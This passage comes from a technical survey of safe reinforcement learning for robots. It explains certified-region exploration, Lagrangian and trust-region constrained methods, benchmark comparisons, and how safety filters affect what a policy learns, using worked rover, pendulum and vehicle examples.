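where l(s′) is the lower end of the confidence interval for g(s′), d is the distance between the squares, and L limits how fast safety can change with distance. For the rover, g is the slope with its sign reversed. Suppose slopes above 25 degrees are unsafe, one square has a slope of at most 15 degrees, and the slope changes by at most 5 degrees per metre. The rover can then certify squares up to 2 metres away, because 15 + 2 × 5 = 25.

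A square is reachable if it is one step from the certified region, and returnable if a path of safe squares leads from it back to that region. A flat crater floor that the rover can enter but not climb out of would pass the safety test but would not be returnable. The returnability requirement comes from SafeMDP, an earlier algorithm presented in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016).

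SafeMDP expands the certified region without regard to reward. SafeExpOpt-MDP plans twice, first as if all uncertain squares were safe and then as if they were all unsafe. A large difference between the two plans' values means exploring could lead to more reward. The agent maximises a weighted average of the two values, but it always chooses its next square from the certified region.

In 100 random grids, SafeExpOpt-MDP earned 77% of the reward available to an agent that knew everything in advance, compared with 70% for SafeMDP, while exploring less. The theoretical guarantee on reward is weak, because Wachi and colleagues prove only that the agent's estimate of its weighted average converges, which does not imply that its reward approaches the best possible. The agent can end up in a low-reward area because it stopped expanding its safe region too soon.

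### Exploring first and earning reward later

SNO-MDP, which Wachi and Sui (2020) present in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, addresses this by separating the two tasks. In the first phase, the agent looks for certified squares that could extend the certified region if measured. It travels through certified squares to the one whose safety value is most uncertain, and repeats this until the uncertainty at every square that could extend the region is below a tolerance ε. In the second phase, the region is fixed and the agent learns where the reward is. It plans with the upper end of each square's confidence interval for reward, so it visits squares that might be valuable and stops seeking out those that turn out not to be.

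Assuming that reward and safety both vary smoothly, Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe square and its policy is close to optimal at all but a finite number of steps. "Optimal" here means optimal within the largest region that an agent could safely learn about from its starting point. A rover's policy can therefore count as optimal even if it misses the richest site on Mars, provided that site lies beyond a ridge the rover cannot cross.

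The first phase can take a long time. By the bound in the proof, halving ε at least quadruples the number of steps, which also grows with the size of the safe region and the time needed to cross it. Wachi and Sui therefore add an early stopping rule. The agent plans as if every uncertain square were safe and as rewarding as the data allow, while valuing certified squares at the low end of their estimates. If the best plan still stays in the certified region, expanding that region further is pointless, so the agent stops.

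On a 40 × 30 grid of real Martian terrain, early stopping raised SNO-MDP's reward from 49% to 78% of what an agent with full knowledge could earn. Without it, SNO-MDP earned less than SafeExpOpt-MDP, which reached 59%, so a policy can evidently be near-optimal in the end and still earn little over the whole run. A looser version of the rule, which weighs how likely each uncertain square is to be safe, earned 81% but has no proof of near-optimality.

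None of the algorithms took an unsafe action in this test. As in the pendulum experiment, though, the margin was fixed at about 1.4 standard deviations on each side of the prediction. A normally distributed value falls below the lower end of such a margin about 8% of the time, so gentle terrain and the other conditions probably helped prevent unsafe actions.

### What these methods give up

All three methods need a safe place to start, because without one the agent could not certify even its first action. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists this requirement as a practical bottleneck, along with the extra conservatism from smoothness bounds, grids and uncertainty margins.

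They also need an environment that changes smoothly from place to place. If a cliff is 1 metre from a square with a slope of 15 degrees, the rover's safety test certifies the edge of the cliff as safe. Wachi and colleagues exclude hazards such as rocks and cliffs for this reason. On a real planet, a rover would need another way to detect them.

Safety constraints partly explain slow exploration, but they are not always the main cause. In a second simulation, on terrain near Holden Crater, the SafeExpOpt-MDP rover scored 67 points. A rover given all the slopes in advance scored 78, and one also given the rewards scored 458. Most of the gap between 67 and 458 came from lacking the locations of the scientific targets, which an unconstrained rover would have lacked too.

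Computation limits all three methods. The time a standard Gaussian process needs for an update grows with the cube of the number of observations, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. The Lyapunov test runs on a grid, so its computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The test does not have to run in real time, because the agent can keep using its last certified policy while the computer checks the next one. But it would still take far more computation for a humanoid robot, which has dozens of state variables, than for the pendulum, which has two.

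Finally, old data can become false, an objection that Zhao and colleagues raise to the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues. Suppose that the agent has certified leans of up to 4 degrees when someone attaches a weight to the pole, which raises the growth factor from 1.2 to 1.4. The motor can now recover only from leans below 2.5 degrees. At 3 degrees, a full push leaves the pole at 3.2 degrees, so it will fall even though it is still inside the certified region. In the theoretical versions of all three methods, each new confidence interval is the overlap between the latest estimate and all earlier ones. This keeps certified states certified, but it also prevents the intervals from widening when the world changes.

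### How far the successors have scaled

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, remove the Gaussian process from SNO-MDP. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, estimates each square's safety as a weighted average of the measurements within a fixed radius. It stores two running sums for the average and a third for its error bound. A new measurement changes these sums only for nearby squares, so an update takes the same time no matter how much data the agent has. They report that CoLSafe-MDP found nearly three times as many safe states as the Gaussian process baseline, in a fraction of the time and without violating the safety constraint.

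Averaging in measurements from neighbouring squares introduces an error of up to L times the radius, which more data cannot reduce. With a slope that changes by up to 5 degrees per metre and a radius of 1 metre, the margin can never fall below 5 degrees. The algorithm also still requires a finite grid and known transitions, so it reduces the work of exploring rovers' maps but does not make the approach any more applicable to a walking robot.

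Other researchers have moved to continuous control. *ActSafe*, a 2024 paper by As, Sukhija and colleagues, describes an agent that plans optimistically about what it might learn and pessimistically about the safety constraint. The paper gives a proof under smoothness assumptions and a practical variant that can learn from images. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) expands a set of controls instead of a set of states. Each trial must, with high probability, stay in the safe region and end where the system can be reset, which is similar to the rover's safe way back.

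*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods such as ActSafe lose their guarantees because they have to approximate a worst case over all plausible dynamics. Its method instead samples a finite number of possible dynamics from the model and requires the policy to be safe under every one. If at least one sample is close to the real system, and the safety limit includes a margin for the difference, the policy is also safe on the real system.

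The proof can require an enormous number of samples. If a sample has a 10% chance of being close enough in one state variable, 29 samples give 95% confidence that at least one is. With four such variables, the chance per sample falls to 0.01%, and the same confidence takes about 30,000 samples. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer were enough in practice. They tested the method on real robotic hardware, and a version that uses an ensemble of neural networks extends it to high-dimensional control tasks, but the proof covers only Gaussian processes, not neural networks.

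Their guarantee also differs in that it limits the expected total cost of each training episode, whereas the methods for the pendulum and the rover constrain every step. The methods that have been used with cameras and hardware therefore have weaker proofs or weaker constraints, and the strict guarantee at every step is still mostly limited to small grids and simple simulated systems.

### Is a certified region a monitor?

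Zhao and colleagues classify the three original methods as end-to-end, but a certified region rules out actions, much like a filter. A practical test is to ask what would happen if an engineer deleted the region and let the agent continue.

SafeExpOpt-MDP and SNO-MDP would fail this test during exploration. At each step the planner picks the best square that the safe region allows, as a policy does behind a preemptive shield. Without that restriction, its optimism about unknown squares would lead it into them. The survey's table also lists both methods as enforcing safety through "action sampling", as it does for Conservative Safety Critics, a layered method. Both agents can therefore reasonably be called layered while they learn. Once SNO-MDP has finished, however, an engineer could store its plan as a list with one move for each square. Because the moves have predictable results, following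 the list would keep the agent in the safe region without further checks.

The method of Berkenkamp and colleagues is closer to a true end-to-end agent. Its certificate applies to the policy as a whole, so the policy can run indefinitely from any state in the certified region without anything checking its actions. In the experiments, however, an exploration rule proposes each action, a test checks whether the action is safe, and the current policy takes over at the edge of the region. Berkenkamp and colleagues call it a "backup policy" in this role.

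This is nearly the structure of Goodall and Belardinelli's monitor, except that their backup controller is fixed. Here the backup is the policy in training, so improving the policy can allow bolder exploration. The monitor is needed only for that exploration, and an engineer can remove it once exploration stops, without retraining the policy. The policy alone is safe only inside the certified region, and there is no second layer to intervene if a gust pushes the pole outside it.

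## Single policies that become safe by the end of training

The methods that expand a certified region check everything in advance, so they are mostly limited to small grids and simple systems. Designers who train in simulation can skip that check. The agent violates its limits while it learns, the violations become training data, and only the final policy has to be safe. No monitor corrects the agent's actions at any point.

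In their survey, Zhao and colleagues list three end-to-end methods of this kind: Lagrangian methods, SSAC and AutoCost. Two related methods, Constrained Policy Optimization and State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization, also try to limit how unsafe each policy can be during training.

### Putting a price on cost

A Lagrangian method turns the budget d on expected total cost into a price λ, called the multiplier. It solves

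max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

If the policy exceeds its budget, the bracket is positive, and raising λ lowers the value without limit. If the policy stays under budget, the lowest value comes from λ = 0, which leaves only the reward. The solution is therefore the policy that earns the most reward within the budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation.

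In practice the algorithm alternates between two small updates. It changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises reward minus priced cost, and then it adjusts the price:

θ ← θ + η (∇J − λ ∇J_C)

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C − d))

Here η and α are learning rates. Suppose a robot crosses a room with wet paint on the floor. Its policy has a single parameter x, the average number of steps per run that it spends in the paint. Each of these steps shortens the route and earns 3 units of reward, so J = 3x and J_C = x. The budget is 5. With both learning rates set to 1, each round adds 3 − λ to x and then adds x − 5 to λ. The best policy has x = 5, and the right value of λ is 3, because the robot then gains nothing by changing x.

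If training starts with the right policy but a price of 1, this happens:

| Update | Cost x | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |

The penalty weight is too low at first, so the robot spends more time in the paint. By the time the weight reaches 3, the cost is already 7, above the budget of 5, so the weight keeps rising. At update 3 the cost is back at 5, but the weight is now too high and pushes the cost down to 3. After six updates the weight and the cost return to their starting values, and the cycle repeats. The average cost is exactly 5, but two of every six policies exceed the budget.

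### Damping the oscillation

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the cycle with control theory. The multiplier is a running sum of past excesses over the cost limit, which makes it a form of integral control. It keeps growing while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. In one of the paper's experiments, the multiplier lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost throughout training, a typical sign of a badly tuned integral controller.

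The swings in the paint example never fade because reward and cost both grow linearly. If each extra step in the paint saved less time than the last, the swings would shrink and the policy would settle at the budget. Lagrangian methods provably converge under certain assumptions, including that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may therefore break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

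To fix this, they make the penalty weight also depend on the current excess and on how fast the cost is changing. In the paint example, suppose the weight is the running sum plus the current excess, x − 5. After the first update the cost is 7 and the running sum is 3, so the weight is 3 + 2 = 5. The cost drops straight back to 5 and stays there. The first overshoot still happens, because the algorithm can correct only an excess it has already measured.

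On Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, this method gave the best results of its time. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates and cancels disturbances. It reports less oscillation than earlier updates, though only in simulation.

### Limiting how far each update goes

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, take a different approach. Their method, CPO, has no price. At each update it looks for the best new policy among those that are close to the current one and that it expects to meet the budget:

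maximise E[A(s, a)]

subject to J_C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

The advantage A(s, a) is how much more reward the agent can expect from taking action a in state s than from following the current policy πₖ. A_C is the same quantity for cost. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two policies choose their actions, and δ is the largest divergence from πₖ that the algorithm allows. The policies within this limit make up the trust region.

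The trust region is necessary because all the data come from the current policy. If that policy always passes a pillar on the left, its data contain nothing about hazards on the right, and a new policy that went right could be far more dangerous than estimated. The trust region allows only small changes to the policy, so the new policy visits mostly familiar states.

Achiam and colleagues prove how wrong the estimate can be. If CPO solves its update exactly, the new policy satisfies

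J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02, the last term is 1,980 times ε_C. Even if ε_C is only 0.01, the expected cost could exceed the budget by almost 20. For comparison, a cost of at most 1 per step can never add up to more than 100 at this discount factor. The bound is therefore loose, and it applies to the average total, so it gives no limit for a single run or a single step.

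A stricter version of the update penalises every change to the policy, so that if the first policy meets the budget, every later one does too. But when γ is close to 1, the penalty is so large that the policy would hardly change, so CPO uses a trust region instead. CPO is also harder to implement than simple Lagrangian methods, which Stooke and colleagues note did as well or better in a 2019 comparison on Safety Gym.

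### Why a limit of zero still allows violations

A budget of zero rules out all violations in theory, but in practice the algorithm has limited data and time to find a policy that meets it.

Suppose a shortcut earns 1 extra unit of reward and has a 1% chance of causing a violation, which carries a penalty of λ. The expected penalty is 0.01λ, so the shortcut remains worthwhile until λ exceeds 100. But each update raises λ in proportion to the violation rate, here by only α × 0.01. With α = 0.005, λ would need two million updates to reach 100, and a training run may have only a few hundred.

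Rare violations are also hard to detect. If a policy fails once in 1,000 runs and the algorithm collects 30 runs per update, 97% of updates contain no failures. In those updates, the reward still pushes the policy towards the shortcut, and the new data contains no penalty to offset it.

A faster multiplier creates a different problem when the budget is zero. The measured cost is never below the budget, so λ can rise but never fall. If an early policy causes many violations, λ can stay high enough to suppress useful behaviour for the rest of training. CPO has no multiplier, but the last term of its bound remains when d is zero, so its theory still allows violations.

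### Charging for danger before the violation

A cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise also gives no warning before a violation happens. In the version of the vehicle example with whole cells and gradual braking, a vehicle at speed 3 and 2 cells from the wall can no longer avoid a crash, but its cost is still 0.

Zhao and colleagues describe SSAC, a 2021 method that uses a safety-oriented energy function, whose value rises with danger. For the vehicle, the energy could be the stopping distance minus the distance to the wall. At speed 3 the vehicle needs 3 cells to stop, so at 2 cells from the wall its energy is 3 − 2 = 1, and any positive value means a crash is unavoidable. SSAC constrains how the energy changes from one step to the next, so the policy can learn that an action is dangerous before anything has gone wrong.

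SSAC also replaces the single multiplier with a neural network λ(s) that gives each state its own price:

J(π) − Σₛ λ(s) (V_C(s) − d)

V_C(s) is the expected total cost from state s onwards. Suppose a robot starts equally often from two doors, with an expected cost of 0 from one and 2 from the other. The average of 1 meets a limit of 1, so a single multiplier stops rising. With a separate multiplier for each door, the second door's multiplier keeps rising until the expected cost from there also meets the limit.

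Zhao and colleagues credit SSAC with reaching policies that commit no violations, but they list no guarantee for it, and the designer has to supply a suitable energy function. A network that outputs multipliers is also harder to train than a single multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the usual gradient step for λ(s) with supervised regression, and reports high reward within the safety constraints on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym.

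*AutoCost* (2023) searches for a warning signal, so a designer doesn't have to supply one. A small neural network computes an extra cost, which is added to the original cost. An evolutionary search tries many such networks, trains agents with them, and keeps the networks whose agents perform well with few violations. For the vehicle, a good network would add a cost when it approaches the wall too fast.

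The search requires a lot of computation because testing each candidate means training an agent. CPO and a Lagrangian agent trained on the extra cost alone committed far fewer violations than agents trained on the original cost alone, but neither reached zero. According to *AutoCost*, the likely reason is that the search had only evaluated the two costs together.

### Bounding the largest cost of a run

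Zhao and colleagues suggest in their survey that one could extend CPO's proof from total costs to the cost of each step. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this by constraining the largest single-step cost in a run, since if that cost is within the limit, the cost of every other step is too.

CPO's mathematics works for sums, and a maximum is not a sum. SCPO, as the method is known, gets round this by adding the largest cost so far, M, to the state. Each step then counts only for the amount by which it raises M:

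D = max(C − M, 0)

Suppose the costs in a run are 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, which total 1.1. The increments D are 0, 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0, and they add up to 0.5, the largest cost. The algorithm can now treat the total of the increments much as CPO treats total cost.

Each update has to satisfy

J_D(πₖ) + E[A_D(s, a)] + 2(H + 1) ε_D √(δ/2) ≤ w

where J_D is the expected largest cost, H is the length of a run, w is the limit, and the expectation sums over the steps of the run. The third term is a margin for estimation error. CPO leaves its margin out of the update, so the error appears in the bound as a possible excess. SCPO includes it, so an exact solution is guaranteed to satisfy J_D(πₖ₊₁) ≤ w.

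This guarantee limits the average, over many runs, of the largest cost in each run. If 99 runs in 100 have no violation and one has a violation of cost 1, J_D is 0.01, which satisfies a limit of 0.01. Zhao, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that violations remain possible once the policy is in use. Their next project was to bound the largest possible cost, and a monitor-guided successor to SCPO followed.

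The practical algorithm is also approximate. The left side of the constraint is an upper bound on a quantity that cannot be negative, so with w = 0 the constraint will almost never hold exactly. When no update satisfies it, the algorithm uses updates that do not raise the estimated cost. It probably does this most of the time when the limit is zero.

In simulations with a limit of zero, SCPO brought the cost close to zero on point, swimmer, drone, ant and walker robots without giving up reward, while five end-to-end methods and two safety layers did not. At that limit, constraining the maximum cost permits the same policies as constraining the discounted total, so the difference must lie in how well the algorithms learn, although Zhao, Chen and colleagues attribute it to the choice of constraint. SCPO does not discount late violations, for example, and it rebalances its training data so that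 the many steps with D = 0 do not outweigh the few with nonzero D. Without the rebalancing, the drone did worse on both reward and cost.

With this method, the humanoid robot had a lower cost per step than with any other method. Its total cost per run was higher than with several others because its detours around the hazards made its runs longer.

### Safety layers and end-to-end methods on the same backbone

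Results are difficult to compare between papers because each uses its own learning algorithm and settings. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) builds seven safe methods on one algorithm, TRPO, with the same network sizes and a cost limit of zero. Five are end-to-end: CPO, PCPO (which projects each new policy back towards the cost limit), a Lagrangian method, FAC (which has a multiplier for each state) and IPO (which penalises a policy more steeply as it nears the limit). The other two add a layer that corrects each action, using a learned linear model of the cost (Safety Layer) or a learned critic (Unrolling Safety Layer).

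The robots had to reach goals, push a ball, chase targets or defend an area. The table shows reward and cost per run at the end of training for four robots that had to reach goals among eight fixed hazards.

| Method | Point | Ant | Three-joint arm | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no safety | 26.2 / 7.5 | 59.4 / 8.0 | 19.9 / 23.9 | 19.6 / 1.7 |
| Lagrangian | 25.5 / 2.5 | 35.0 / 2.8 | 6.1 / 2.1 | 17.5 / 1.0 |
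| FAC | 27.0 / 2.2 | 48.3 / 5.7 | 10.1 / 3.3 | 17.0 / 1.1 |
| IPO | 20.3 / 4.4 | 2.6 / 6.3 | 2.4 / 12.6 | 15.7 / 0.9 |
| CPO | 25.9 / 3.2 | 60.2 / 8.1 | 16.3 / 22.1 | 18.4 / 1.0 |
| PCPO | 24.9 / 3.7 | 60.4 / 8.9 | 21.5 / 16.3 | 5.0 / 0.2 |
| Safety Layer | 19.1 / 3.5 | 24.1 / 46.0 | 4.2 / 0.5 | 11.0 / 0.2 |
| Unrolling Safety Layer | 24.7 / 7.0 | 59.2 / 9.2 | 15.7 / 8.7 | 17.4 / 1.1 |

No method reached zero cost. With fixed hazards, an end-to-end method had the lowest cost for seven of the nine robots, and the Safety Layer had the lowest for the arm and the drone. When the hazards moved towards the robot, end-to-end methods had the lowest cost for the point, swimmer, ant, walker, humanoid and both arm robots.

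*GUARD* is inconsistent about how well the safety layers reduce cost. Its discussion first ranks them best, but later places them behind the Lagrangian and CPO families. The figures for the goal-reaching tasks support the later ranking, although the safety layers can perform best on robots with simple dynamics.

The Safety Layer failed on the ant, a four-legged robot with eight joints, raising the cost from 8.0 to 46.0. It assumes that cost changes linearly with the action, but the ant's movements are too complicated for that to hold. A correction based on a wrong slope can push a harmless action towards a hazard.

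The Lagrangian method reduced cost most consistently, but on the complex robots it lost 41% of the reward (the ant) and 70% (the arm). CPO lost no reward on the ant but was no safer there than plain TRPO. The Unrolling Safety Layer offered the best compromise on the arm, where it kept 79% of the reward and removed almost two thirds of the cost.

Each result is an average over only two training runs. The results are also weak evidence about monitors in general, because both layers had to learn about cost from data. A shield with a correct model of the environment would not make the same errors.

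### Results from 2026

The older methods have had mixed results in more recent tests. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark with eight environments, a Lagrangian version of PPO (another standard algorithm) had the best safety record and was the only baseline to meet every cost limit on the two harder levels. *SteinGate* (2026) reports that both Lagrangian methods and methods that add the remaining budget to the state went over the limit on Safety-Gymnasium. The two findings are compatible because the environments and settings differ, but they suggest that a Lagrangian method's success depends heavily on the task.

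*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports nonzero violation rates below 0.5% on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with rewards close to the best baseline's.

### Setting subgoals

All the methods above train a flat policy, which chooses every action directly. In ITES, the method of Gorbov and colleagues, a high-level policy instead sets subgoals for a low-level one, and neither policy has a monitor.

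A cost model learns to estimate the probability that a location is safe, and its estimates steer the high-level policy towards safe subgoals. Because a safe subgoal may lie behind an obstacle, the high-level policy also has a Lagrange multiplier on the expected cost of the rest of the run. The low-level policy practises in a learned model of the environment, which predicts up to about ten steps ahead from the current state. Training rewards the policy if a randomly chosen step among them looks safe.

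Gorbov and colleagues compared ITES with flat policies on three Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 40. TD3-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian add a multiplier to standard algorithms, FOCOPS and CUP use simplified constrained updates, and SafeDreamer plans in a learned model. The table gives reward and cost averaged over five training runs. In the sparse task, the robot earns reward only for reaching a goal.

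| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | PointGoal, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITES | 19.6 / 32.8 | 18.3 / 21.7 | 8.6 / 33.5 |
| FOCOPS | 15.0 / 33.7 | 15.2 / 31.7 | 7.6 / 22.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.0 / 25.8 | 13.3 / 21.7 | 6.9 / 32.6 |
| CUP | 14.4 / 19.0 | 6.1 / 36.1 | 1.8 / 12.9 |
| SafeDreamer | 12.0 / 10.3 | 6.6 / 0 | 0.5 / 3.2 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 15.8 / 56.2 | 8.2 / 53.7 | 0.1 / 64.7 |

ITES earned the most reward on all three tasks and stayed within the limit. However, each step inside a hazard costs 1, so a cost of 32.8 means the robot spent about 33 steps per run in hazards. This counts as safe under the budget that Gorbov and colleagues set, but it would fail any state-wise limit. Only SafeDreamer recorded a cost of zero, which it did on CarGoal, where it earned about a third of ITES's reward.

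The advantage of subgoals was larger in a C-shaped maze, where an ant robot has to move away from its goal before reaching it. ITES succeeded in 88% of runs with a cost of 15.2, below the limit of 25. FOCOPS, CUP and SafeDreamer also met the limit but never reached the goal, mostly because they stood still. A low cost is therefore weak evidence of safe behaviour unless the agent also completes its task.

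Subgoals seem to account for most of this success, because two other subgoal-based agents, one of them with no safety training, reached the goal about as often. ITES's safety components reduced the cost by 42% compared with a hierarchy that used only a Lagrange multiplier. ITES still needs a designer to specify, for each task, how states correspond to goals.

### Violations in training and tests afterwards

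Constraints reduce violations less during training than in the final policy. In GUARD's point-robot task with fixed hazards, the unconstrained agent averaged a cost of 0.0067 per step over six million training steps, or about 40,000 in total. The Lagrangian agent averaged 0.0034, or about 20,000 in total. This was half the unconstrained agent's total, although the Lagrangian agent's final policy had a third of the unconstrained policy's cost. Accumulating that much cost during training is harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable on most physical machines.

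In exchange, these methods work on a much wider range of systems. They need a cost signal and an environment where the agent's failures are acceptable, but not equations of motion, a backup controller, a smooth environment or a policy that is safe from the start. Zhao, Sun and colleagues could run the same code on nine robots, from a point on a plane to a humanoid. Once training ends, the machine only has to evaluate a neural network, with no check or optimisation at each step.

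Because no proof covers each step, engineers have to test the final policy. If it completes 3,000 independent runs without a violation, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 will contain one. That figure holds only if the policy later faces the same mix of situations as in the tests.

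## What a policy learns while a monitor corrects it

Suppose two vehicles train behind the barrier filter, which limits their speed to 2h. One policy always proposes v = 12h and the other v = 5h. The filter lowers both proposals to 2h, so both vehicles lose 20% of their distance at each step and earn the same reward. If an engineer then removes the filter, the first vehicle's next distance is

h − 0.1 × 12h = −0.2h

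and it hits the wall in one step. The second vehicle's next distance is

h − 0.1 × 5h = 0.5h

so it halves its distance at every step and never reaches the wall.

More training with the filter in place would not have revealed the difference, because both policies produce the same distances and rewards. Even the second policy has not learned the filter's rule. It is safe only because its proposals happen to stay below the true limit of 10h.

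### Many proposals, one executed action

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect action aliasing. A filter corrects several unsafe proposals to the same safe action, so the reward does not depend on which one the policy proposed. For the vehicle, the filter corrects every proposed speed above 2h to 2h.

When a machine has more than one control, aliasing may hide only part of a proposal. Suppose a drone's filter limits its forward speed to 2 m/s and leaves its sideways speed alone. With speeds written as (forward, sideways), the filter changes both (12, 1) and (5, 1) to (2, 1), but it changes (5, 3) to (2, 3). The drone can still learn from the reward which sideways speed is best, but not that 12 m/s is further over the forward limit than 5 m/s. If the filter also limits the sideways speed to 1 m/s, all three proposals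 become (2, 1). Aliasing therefore hides more at the corners of the safe set, where two limits apply at once.

### Where the gradient disappears

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of fitting a filter into an actor-critic algorithm, which trains two networks together. The actor is the task policy π, with parameters θ. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. For a deterministic policy, each update moves θ in the direction

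∇J = E[ ∇θ π(s) · ∇ₐ Q(s, a) ]

The second factor is the slope of the critic, which shows whether a faster or slower speed would earn more reward. The first factor gives the change in θ that would move the proposal in that direction. If either factor is zero, the policy does not change.

The simpler arrangement treats the filter as part of the environment. The learning algorithm needs no changes, and the critic scores proposed actions. Suppose the vehicle is 1 metre from the wall and its reward at each step equals its executed speed. The true value then rises with the proposed speed up to 2 m/s. Above that, its slope is zero because every faster proposal has the same outcome. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

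The alternative is to make the filter the last layer of the policy. The critic then scores executed actions, and the algorithm differentiates through the filter, which for the vehicle is F(v) = min(v, 2h):

∇J = E[ ∇θ π(s) · F′(v) · ∇Q(s, F(v)) ]

F′, the derivative of the executed speed with respect to the proposed speed, is 1 below the limit and 0 above it. If the limit is 2 m/s, raising a proposal from 5 to 6 m/s does not change the executed speed, so the policy does not update even when the critic's slope at 2 m/s is steep. When there are several controls, F′ is a matrix that removes the part of the update perpendicular to the limit.

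The zero slope is harder to escape in the second arrangement. In the first, the true value has zero slope, but the critic is a neural network that only approximates that value. Markgraf and colleagues point out that the network's errors can leave some slope for the policy to follow. That slope may point the wrong way, since a network that has seen value rise with speed up to 2 m/s could easily predict that it keeps rising. In the second arrangement, the zero comes from the filter's formula, so it is there however accurate the critic is.

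One experiment used a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, in a single fixed state where the best action is also safe. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action after 50 updates. With the filter in the environment, the policy's action settled outside the safe set, where the filter's correction would not have produced the best action. With the filter as a layer, the action did not move at right angles to the boundary of the safe set, and it also missed the best action.

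For some stochastic policies, it makes no difference whether the filter belongs to the environment or to the policy. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) scores each sampled action by comparing the rewards that followed with the value of the state. These quantities are the same in both arrangements, and Markgraf and colleagues prove that every update is identical too. The aliasing remains in both, because samples of 5 and 12 m/s receive the same score.

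### The same optimum, with the filter on

Markgraf and colleagues also prove that the two arrangements have the same optimal values. They differ only in whether the correction is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment, so any behaviour available in one is available in the other. The proof assumes that the safe actions form a convex set, which guarantees that each proposed action has a single nearest safe action.

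The theorem compares returns with the filter in place. If reward grows with speed, policies that propose 2h, 5h and 12h are all optimal with the filter. An algorithm can therefore converge to such a policy even if it crashes without the filter.

### Recording the proposed or the executed action

After each step, the algorithm stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. When the filter has intervened, the designer has to decide which action to store. At 1 metre from the wall, with a proposal of 12 m/s, the two possible entries are:

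| Stored action | Distance | Speed | Reward | Next distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 1 | 12 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Executed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |

If the algorithm stores the proposed action, it learns that driving at 12 m/s leaves the vehicle 0.8 metres from the wall, which is true only while the filter is in place.

Recording the executed action gives an entry that is true with or without the filter. But the data then contain nothing about 12 m/s, so the critic has to extrapolate. If faster driving earned more reward at the speeds in the data, the critic's estimate for 12 m/s will probably be high, and the policy may keep proposing that speed. The algorithm must also be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions its own policy did not choose.

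The executed action causes a technical problem for on-policy algorithms such as A2C. A stochastic policy spreads its probability smoothly over all speeds, but the filter moves all the probability above 2 m/s to exactly 2 m/s, which leaves a spike with no usable formula. Markgraf and colleagues avoid this problem by relying on a 2020 proof by Gros, Zanon and Bemporad that the update is correct on average if it combines the value of the executed action with the probability of the proposed one.

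A designer can also store both, the executed action with its real outcome and the proposed action with a penalty.

Storing the policy's proposed action, rather than the corrected one, does not always make the policy depend on the monitor. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to drift along a curved path. The policy proposed the curvature to follow, and a filter adjusted it to keep the car's predicted position within 1.5 metres of the path over the next ten steps. The algorithm learned from the proposed curvature, with no penalty for corrections.

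Early in training, the filter made large corrections, and the car still went so far off the path that the run ended early. Late in training, the policy proposed smoother actions and the filter had little to correct. This is probably because the reward was highest when the car was on the path, so it favored the same behavior as the filter. The vehicle rewarded for driving faster has no such incentive to stay away from its limit.

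Zhou and colleagues suggest that engineers could remove the filter after enough training to save computing time. They did not test this, and their evidence that the filter's corrections shrink comes from three example runs. With the filter on, the trained car's average distance from the path was 26% smaller than that of a car that had trained and driven without one.

### Charging for corrections

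The usual remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. At h = 1, the filter corrects a proposal of 12 m/s by 10 m/s and a proposal of 5 m/s by 3 m/s. The table shows the reward for each proposal under four schemes, assuming the reward before the penalty equals the executed speed.

| Proposal (m/s) | Correction | No penalty | Constant penalty of 1 | 0.1 × correction | 0.1 × correction² |
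|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

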